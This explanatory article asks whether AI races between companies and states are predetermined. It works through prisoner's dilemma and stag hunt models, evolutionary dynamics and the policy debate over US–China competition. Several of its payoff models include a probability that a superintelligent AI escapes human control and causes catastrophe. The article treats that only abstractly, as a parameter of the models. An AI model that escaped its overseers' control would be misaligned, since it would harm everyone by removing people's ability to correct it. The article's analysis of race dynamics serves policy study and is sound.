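# Whether AI races and other competitive outcomes are predetermined

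## What it means to say that a race is predetermined

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Moving faster leaves less time to test a system and learn how to control it. Many people who accept this still expect the race to go on at full speed, because they think whoever slows down for safety will lose to someone who does not. Some go further and treat the outcome as predetermined. The question of whether competition determines outcomes in this way is older than AI. Biologists ask it about cooperation among animals, and historians ask it about arms races. Much of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

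In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer who fears the technology makes no one safer by holding back. The other developers continue, so the technology arrives at nearly the same date, built by people who did not hold back and are therefore probably less careful. The rival reasons in the same way. They may all race even if none of them is reckless and all of them sincerely prefer a world in which everyone goes slowly.

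Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that it is "fanciful" to hope that shared fear of a disaster will bring the rivals to a treaty. Governments that take advanced AI seriously enough to fear it, he argued, will also see that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates whom. They would therefore be tempted to cheat on the treaty that their fear made desirable. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In China, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua likewise told the Global Times reporter Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*,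 that "no company will actually slow down".

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive work. It identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it would let its owner dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that power; and some rival is already racing or probably will be.

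Critics dispute different parts of this. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argued in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that advanced AI itself may win the race, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the rivals to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint may drown everybody. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, called talk of a race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because China has good reason to speed up if American companies keep announcing that the loser faces permanent subjugation.

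People who argue about whether a race is "inevitable" use the word in different senses. It can mean that racing is each side's best move whatever the others do. It can mean that racing is the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which no side would gain by changing its own choice alone. It can mean that those who race eventually displace those who do not, whatever anyone intends. It can also mean that past races have always run their course. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

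### Best moves and stable outcomes

Game theorists write a choice facing two players as a payoff matrix. Each player either cooperates, which in a race means holding back for safety, or defects, which means pressing ahead. Each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. Everything depends on their order. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, shows how little has to change to turn one game into another:

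| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
| "Prisoner's delight" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so both players defect and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. An arms race can have the same structure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a toy example in which a state loses 1 point by building a weapon and takes 2 points from its neighbour if only it has one. If neither state builds, both get 0. If both build, neither takes anything from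 the other, and each gets −1. If only one builds, it gets 1 and its neighbour gets −2.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the reasoning requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither has to predict what the other will do, and neither trust nor an unenforced promise changes the best choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing this way, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, of which only the order matters. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The claim that racing is best whatever others do is very strong, because it fails if holding back is the better response to even one possible move by the rival. Grace attempts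 to supply such a case with the example of thin ice. If sprinting alone is likely to drown the sprinter too, the payoff for racing alone (T) may fall below the payoff when both sides hold back (R).

The game may then be a stag hunt. Skyrms illustrates this with two men sitting side by side in a rowing boat, each with one oar. If both row, they get home, but if only one does, the boat goes in circles. Each man does best to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests.

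An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. In an example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two friends prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so they have two equilibria, one at each shop. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, and the payoffs alone don't guarantee which the players will reach. If AI rivals also have an equilibrium in which they hold back, then racing is not the only equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues sort the possible contests over superintelligence into four types and find that a race is the only stable outcome in just one. Which type fits the real rivals depends on their payoffs, the subject of the next section.

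In a game like this, with two moves and the same payoffs for both players, saying that defection is "best whatever others do" is equivalent to saying that mutual defection is "the only equilibrium". With more moves, the two claims can differ. The encyclopedia entry on the prisoner's dilemma adds a third move, "neither", and sets the payoffs so that cooperating is the best reply to it. Defection is then no longer best against everything, but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because "neither" is never a player's best reply and so no pair of choices that includes it is stable. In another version, the third move is to opt out, for a payoff between P and R. Mutual defection is then not an equilibrium, since either player does better by leaving, and neither is mutual cooperation, because T still exceeds R. The claim that racing is the only equilibrium therefore depends on a complete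 list of the moves open to the players, and a two-by-two table leaves most of them out. Grace similarly argues that the winning move, where possible, is to leave the game.

A race can also be predetermined even if only one side always does best by racing. Suppose the other side would rather hold back if its rival did, but knows that its rival will race. If its best response to a racer is to race, both sides will race.

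In a stag hunt, by contrast, the outcome depends on what each player believes the others will do. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes the story from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can desert the others for a hare. Suppose there are two hunters, and a hare is worth 3, a share of the stag 4 and a failed hunt 0. A hunter who thinks the partner will stay with probability q expects 4q from hunting the stag, which beats the hare only if q is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and puts the odds at even, therefore takes the hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant for this reason, although both hunters would be better off with the stag.

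The force of the critics' objections depends on which game the race resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival's decision to race is neither certain nor beyond influence. That does not by itself rebut the claim that racing is best whatever others do, since in a true prisoner's dilemma a player should defect even if the rival is certain to hold back. It matters a great deal in a stag hunt. Werner's self-fulfilling prophecy likewise requires a game in which expectations affect the best choice, or one in which talk changes what each side thinks it stands to lose.

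An equilibrium is also not a forecast. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection, the equilibrium strategy. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through all of them.

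### Strategies that are copied

The claim that racers displace everyone else does not assume that players reason. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population of strategies, in which those that earn more become more common. Strategies spread among animals through reproduction, and among firms or governments when they imitate whoever is doing well or when those that do badly disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that "evolution" in this theory may just as well be cultural. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff.

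In a large population whose members meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table, a cooperator earns 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, where p is the share of cooperators. A defector earns 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which is 1 more whatever p is. If cooperators start as half the population, their share falls to 40 per cent in the next generation, then 30, then 21, and keeps shrinking towards zero. In the stag hunt a defector always earns 2, so cooperators do better and spread if they are more than half the population, and die out if they are less than half.

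The test for whether a strategy can hold its ground in such a population is evolutionary stability, an idea that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that a newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
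- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that a newcomer does equally well against residents but residents do better against newcomers.

The second condition is needed because a new strategy can sometimes spread even when everyone is in an ordinary equilibrium. Suppose everyone plays a strategy that earns 1 against any opponent, and a newcomer arrives whose strategy also earns 1 against the residents but 2 against its own kind. The residents are in equilibrium because none of them gains by switching alone, but the newcomer's strategy starts to spread once two newcomers meet.

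By this test, defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma (2 against 1) and cooperation is not (3 against 4). In the stag hunt, both cooperation and defection are stable. In some other games, neither type takes over. In the hawk–dove game, hawks fight over a prize, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, because whichever type is rarer does better.

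A population in which cooperators keep or increase their share would refute the claim of displacement. Skyrms explains that in a true prisoner's dilemma with random pairing in a large population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors do better and selection increases their share. Every explanation of lasting cooperation therefore changes either the game or who meets whom. Within its assumptions the displacement claim is a theorem, so careful developers who earn less lose ground however sincere they are. Those assumptions may not fit AI races, because two governments and a handful of laboratories are hardly a large population and do not meet at random.

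### The appeal to history

The claim that races always run their course is in principle the easiest of the four to refute, because one race that stopped short would disprove it. In practice it is hard to refute, because people can call almost any ending the race's "course" after the event. The claim has content only if its defenders say beforehand what counts as running its course, whether that is a war, a clear winner or a build-up to the limit of what both sides can afford.

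Aschenbrenner does not hold this view without restriction. In a footnote he grants that arms control in the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals substantially. He argues that it worked because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. Where disarmament goes nearly to zero, or technology is changing fast, he thinks a country that cheats can leap ahead, and he cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as agreements that made matters worse. This argument is better than the slogan because it rests on a stated condition, that a small lead decides everything, and an opponent can check whether that condition holds for AI.

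### What "contingent" means

An outcome is contingent, the opposite of predetermined, if it depends on conditions, choices or chance that could have been otherwise. A contingent outcome can still have causes. Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to its starting conditions, the more contingent it is. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* treats an outcome as inevitable if all or most of the possible paths lead to it.

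The two populations above show the difference, though both follow the same fixed rule and neither involves chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, every starting mix with at least one defector ends in defection, so that outcome is close to inevitable. In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting mix. Biologists add a second kind of contingency, in which chance can lead identical starting points to different outcomes. *Approaches to Macroevolution* distinguishes this from dependence on history, the kind seen in the stag hunt.

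A contingent outcome can still be very hard to change. Skyrms argues that a population of hare hunters can't become stag hunters under the replicator dynamics. With his payoffs, more than three quarters of them would have to switch at once before stag became worth hunting. Adding a small amount of random error makes the switch possible, but the population still spends almost all its time hunting hare. Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose that a stag hunt fails if anyone deserts, and that a hunter is 95 per cent sure of each partner separately. With one partner, that is enough to make stag worth hunting. With ten, the chance that all of them stay is only about 60 per cent, so the hunter does better to hunt hare.

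An outcome that is not predetermined may still be bad, because cooperation depends on conditions as much as racing does. In Skyrms's stag hunt, cooperation is harder to establish than to lose. A population of hare hunters needs more than three quarters of its members to switch together to cooperative stag hunting, while a population of stag hunters begins to shift to hare once more than a quarter have deserted.

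## Which game the rivals are playing

Whether two AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mainly on whether each gains more from racing while the other holds back (T) than from mutual restraint (R).

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this comparison into a formula. This is the August 2026 post whose toy arms race appears above. Two players each decide whether to pause or to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth L. If the AI escapes human control, both players get D, for doom, a large negative number. Whoever builds causes doom with probability p. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one.

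If neither builds, nothing changes, so R = 0. The other payoffs are:

- T = (1 − p)W + pD for a player who builds alone;
- S = (1 − p)L + pD for a player who pauses while the other builds;
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD for each player if both build.

P is larger than S whenever winning is better than losing, because the risk of doom is the same in both cases and joining the race brings an even chance of winning it. A player therefore always does best to build if the rival builds. If the rival pauses, the best choice depends on whether T is above zero. T falls as p rises, and it reaches zero when (1 − p)W = p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss from doom. Solving for p gives the threshold:

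p* = W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below p*, provided both players would rather pause together than race together, and a stag hunt above it. If W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, p* is 10 per cent.

| Chance of doom (p) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

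If the chance of doom is 5 per cent, a lone builder expects 0.95 from winning and −0.45 from doom, a net gain. At 20 per cent the figures are 0.8 and −1.8, so even a completely selfish player would rather not build the technology if the rival also holds back. The risk above which building alone is no longer worthwhile depends on the stakes. It is 50 per cent if doom is only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad.

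L does not appear in the formula for p*. However terrible losing would be, it gives no reason to build against a rival who pauses, because that rival can't win. So in this model the fear of losing, which is the usual justification for racing, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much confidence a pause requires

The fear of losing still matters, because nobody can be certain that the rival will pause. Let q be the probability that it will. Pausing is worth (1 − q)S, and building is worth qT + (1 − q)P. With the payoffs above, pausing is better when

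q > (1 − p)/(9p).

At p = 10 per cent a player would have to be completely certain of the rival. At 15 per cent it needs to be 63 per cent sure, and at 20 per cent only 44 per cent sure. (Pausing becomes risk-dominant at about 18 per cent, where the required confidence drops to one half.)

The required confidence does depend on L. With p at 20 per cent, it is 29 per cent if losing does no harm, 44 per cent if L is −1, and 80 per cent if losing is as bad as doom. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about seeing defeat as equal to doom. These three recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and expect similar reasoning to lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the model, such officials might still be in a stag hunt, but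 they would need strong evidence about their rival before pausing.

A lead changes the figures too. Suppose that one side would win a race 80 per cent of the time. With p at 20 per cent, the leader has to be 56 per cent sure that the other side will pause before it will pause too. The laggard has to be only 24 per cent sure, since it gains little by joining a race it will probably lose. If p is below about 6 per cent, the leader prefers a race even to a mutual pause, so it has no use for a treaty even if it trusts the other side completely.

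### If somebody is certain to build it

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, start from a different premise. They assume that exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses only its pace, either a baseline or an accelerated programme that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B, both positive. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The payoffs are:

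- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country does better by accelerating against a restrained rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is what the country expects to gain from a better chance of being first, and c is what it loses by accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss and a stag hunt if it is smaller. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. With c = 1, T is 7, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3, so both countries accelerate. With c = 3, R is still 6 but T is 5, so restraint is stable if each country expects it of the other.

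The study's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its model allows both games. In the doom model, nobody wins or loses if both players pause, whereas in the RAND model, one country still ends up with AGI and the other without it when both hold back. The gap between first and second place, A − B, therefore helps determine which game they are playing. A government that equates second place with subjugation will see an enormous gap and may accelerate even against a rival it trusts completely. This is a serious problem for proposals to slow development without stopping it, and the case for inevitability is strongest here because somebody can still win under an agreement on pace.

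Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability n, and the countries choose again. Meanwhile each earns a return on its less advanced AI. Call this C per round if both keep to the baseline, F for a country that accelerates alone and G if both accelerate. If each country has to choose one pace and keep it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

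((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the prisoner's dilemma figures above, the square bracket equals 1. Restraint then has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50 per cent. But whenever the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, C must be larger than F, which is doubtful in any market where the faster developer wins the customers.

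If countries can react to each other, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. This threat sustains restraint if AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, both countries earn more by going slowly together than by racing together (C is larger than G), and each can detect the other's acceleration.

### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions and conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Keeping control of the system would also be hardest in this case, because only extremely fast progress could produce so large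 an advantage. The few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, ending the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect. The United States and China would therefore both prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

Their illustrative payoffs, on the reading that fits their text, are 10 for each side if both cooperate and 1 for each if both defect. A side that defects alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a player needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate, compared with 63 per cent in the doom model with p at 15 per cent. The claim that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough is based on these payoffs. Both games are stag hunts, so knowing that a game is a stag hunt reveals little about how good the inspections would have to be.

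Katzke and Futerman also describe how a cautious state could end up racing. The United States might believe it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds one. It might also believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It would then build, because building seems less risky than waiting. If better information lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to 5 per cent, it would wait, even with the same values.

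Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the exact payoffs, as an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower P, the payoff when both sides race, from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower T, the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. T now equals R, the payoff when both show restraint, so racing and restraint do equally well against a restrained rival, but racing still does better against a racer. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a player with any doubt about the other does better by racing. The game becomes a real stag hunt only if the danger also lowers the lone racer's payoff, as it does in the doom model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory,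 which would be a stronger reason against racing than their figures reflect.

### The assumptions that decide the matter

Nobody knows the true value of p, so the players act on what they believe it is. If the true chance of doom is 20 per cent but both governments believe it is 5 per cent, both see a prisoner's dilemma and race. Their expected payoff is −1.8, when a pause would have given them 0. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Beliefs about military power matter in the same way. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, even if they are wrong.

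Rivals may also disagree about p. If one side puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the optimist builds whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this and builds too, because building gives it −1.8 and holding back gives it −2.6. One optimist is enough to start a race between two players, even if the other would have kept any agreement. The more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist.

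A subtler disagreement arises when each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose that each gives itself a 5 per cent chance of causing doom and its rival 25 per cent. Each then expects a payoff of 0.5 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −1.25 if both build and −3 if only its rival builds. Each does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though the two could agree that the average project carries a 15 per cent risk, well above the threshold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Such estimates favour a pause only if the people who give them think their own company would be nearly as dangerous as anyone else's.

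The model also assumes that whoever comes first can stop everyone else. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and that a laggard can steal the leader's model or train its own on that model's answers. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a batch of Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

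If these doubts are right, winning is worth less. Halving W in the example lowers the threshold for a stag hunt from 10 to about 5 per cent. The doubts may not hold if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a small lead could then quickly grow into a large one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder to keep control, so p would rise along with W. Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken part of the trust dilemma, since a rival has less reason to start a war over a project that can't defeat it. The two sides may then be left with ordinary competition, with smaller prizes and dangers, which can still be a prisoner's dilemma.

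The last assumption, that the loser's AI is harmless, works against cooperation because a second racer then adds no danger, so joining a race is always better than staying out. Suppose instead that both AIs are finished and each independently causes doom with probability p. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, a player whose rival is building does better to stay out if p is above 11 per cent. At 20 per cent, staying out is worth −2.6 and joining −3.24, so pausing is best whatever the rival does. If the loser's AI is only half as likely as the winner's to cause doom, the threshold rises to 22 per cent. Abraham and colleagues make a similar simplification by keeping c the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that changing this would change the game.

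### Whether belief in a race can create one

In a stag hunt, a false belief about the rival can come true because a government acts on it. With p at 15 per cent, a government does best to pause if it is 70 per cent sure that its rival will pause, but to build if it is only 60 per cent sure. A persuasive story that the rival is racing could lower its confidence by that much, even if neither the technology nor what anyone wants had changed. Once the rival sees the first government building, it has good reason to build as well.

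In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) drew an early distinction between the dangers of talking about an AI race and the dangers of having one. They granted that the talk reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's ambitious national goals. Mistaken beliefs about a race have had real effects before. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the United States had about forty in operation, a lead of ten to one, and its unnecessary rush brought these weapons into service sooner.

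Talk of subjugating the loser, which Werner warned about, also means a rival needs more confidence before it will pause, and it can weaken the other side's advocates of caution. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting that summer complained that the declaration made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

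Whether China is racing to AGI is disputed. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and argued that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke reported finding no sign of a giant state project to build AGI. They wrote that China's leaders had not made it a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

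Later evidence partly supports them. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" towards it, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026) likewise describes officials intent on state control and domestic use. These accounts are not all independent, since the Transformer article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject. Public plans would also be unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

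The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was speaking openly about AI that improves itself. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. Much of this disagreement is about who counts as a racer. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that their government has organised a national effort to build it first.

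It is harder to tell whether China is holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's focus on applying AI suits a country with strong industries and plenty of specialised data. But Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American competitors, so betting on computing power would make little sense even if they wanted to race. If scarcity is the main reason they are holding back, more chips could change their behaviour. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

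## How selection and chance displace or keep cooperators

Racing can spread through an industry by imitation, even if nobody has worked out that it is the best move. The continuous form of the replicator dynamics, a model in which more successful strategies become more common, makes it easier to see what drives the result.

Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population, so that 1 − x is the share of defectors. The replicator equation for two strategies is

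dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The left side is the speed at which the cooperators' share changes. On the right, f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. If players meet at random, each meets a cooperator with probability x, so

- f_C = xR + (1 − x)S
- f_D = xT + (1 − x)P

The difference f_C − f_D sets the direction of change. Cooperators gain ground when it is positive and lose ground when it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the pace. It is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when one of them is missing, because a strategy that nobody uses has nobody to copy it from. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

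f_C − f_D = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

### Where defection is certain to win

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R and P is larger than S. Both terms are therefore negative, so the share of cooperators falls whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors.

Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma approaches zero from any mixed start. This follows from the odds x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators for each defector. The logarithm of these odds changes at the rate f_C − f_D, which is negative and at least as large in size as the smaller of the two gaps, T − R and P − S. The odds therefore shrink by at least a fixed proportion in every unit of time. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), both gaps equal 1. A population with 99 cooperators for each defector then reaches an even split after about 4.6 units of time, and has 99 defectors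 for each cooperator after about 9.2.

The claim that racers displace everyone else rests on this theorem. A large majority of cooperators only delays the result. But the proof depends on several assumptions, and real competitors may violate any of them.

| Assumption | What relaxes it |
|---|---|
| Players meet once and know nothing of each other's past | Repeated dealings and reputation |
| Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else | Kinship, networks and groups that bring cooperators together |
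| The payoffs are fixed | Sanctions and binding agreements |
| Players copy success and do not look ahead | Foresight |
| Only two strategies exist | Opting out, or cooperating on conditions |
| The population is so large that luck averages out | Small numbers |

The biologist Martin Nowak argues that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism is at work. His *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006) discusses kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. Each of these mechanisms relaxes one of the first two assumptions in the table, so none contradicts the theorem.

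### Tipping points

In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so the first term in the payoff difference is positive while the second is still negative. They cancel out when the share of cooperators is

x* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

If the share of cooperators is above x*, they spread until nobody defects, and if it is below x*, they die out. A population exactly at x* would stay there, but the smallest disturbance would send it towards full cooperation or full defection. P − S is what a lone cooperator among defectors loses by cooperating, and R − T is what a lone defector among cooperators loses by defecting. If R − T stays the same, a larger P − S raises x*, so cooperators need a larger initial share to spread.

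With the payoffs from the earlier doom model of the AI race, the tipping point is (1 − p)/(9p), where p is the chance of doom. This equals the confidence in a rival that a single player needs before it pauses, because the chance that a randomly chosen rival pauses is x, the share of developers that pause. If p is 20 per cent, pausing spreads once more than 44 per cent of developers pause. An industry that starts with half its developers pausing therefore ends with all of them pausing, while one with the same technology and payoffs that starts with 40 per cent ends in a universal race. If p is 15 per cent instead, the tipping point rises to 63 per cent, and the industry that starts at half also ends up racing.

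### Luck in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out chance. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) includes it by modelling a population of fixed size N. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how strongly the game affects reproduction, so when w is zero the outcome depends only on chance.

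Without new mutations, one strategy eventually takes over such a population entirely, which biologists call fixation. If only chance matters, every individual is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over, so a single newcomer succeeds with probability 1/N. Selection favours the newcomer's takeover if its probability of fixation, ρ, is higher than this neutral benchmark.

Let f(i) be the fitness of a cooperator and g(i) that of a defector when the population contains i cooperators. The chance that a single cooperator takes over is then

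ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₍N−1₎), where rᵢ = g(i)/f(i)

Each ratio rᵢ is the chance that the next change removes a cooperator divided by the chance that it adds one. If every ratio is 1, the denominator is N and the result is the neutral benchmark.

Selection works against a lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma at every population size, but it makes defection only more likely in a small population and close to certain in a large one. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 and w = 0.1, a single cooperator among four defectors has a 15 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent by luck alone, while a single defector among four cooperators has a 25 per cent chance. In a population of 100, the lone cooperator's chance drops to about one in 80,000, compared with one in 100 by luck alone.

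In a stag hunt, a lone cooperator also starts at a disadvantage, and its descendants need luck to get past the tipping point. Nowak and colleagues proved that in a large population under weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be under neutral drift if the tipping point is below one third of the population.

The one-third fraction comes from the formula for ρ. The ratio r₁ appears in every product, r₂ in all but one, and so on, so the steps at which cooperators are rare affect ρ most. With these weights, the average share of cooperators is one third. The test is therefore whether cooperators would earn more than defectors if they made up a third of the population, that is, whether R + 2S exceeds T + 2P.

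Selection can favour a newcomer that will usually disappear, such as one with a 1.1 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100. The rule also requires selection to be weak enough for the population size. If the strength of selection, w, stays fixed while the population size, N, grows, the chance of a takeover in a stag hunt goes to zero. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* adds that a similar rule may not hold when population size varies.

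### Which outcome lasts longest

Fixation would be permanent if nobody ever tried anything new. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) assume that players keep making occasional random changes of strategy indefinitely, so the population can always leave an equilibrium. They found that in a game such as the stag hunt, when these changes are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which economists therefore call stochastically stable. The economist Peyton Young published a closely related result the same year.

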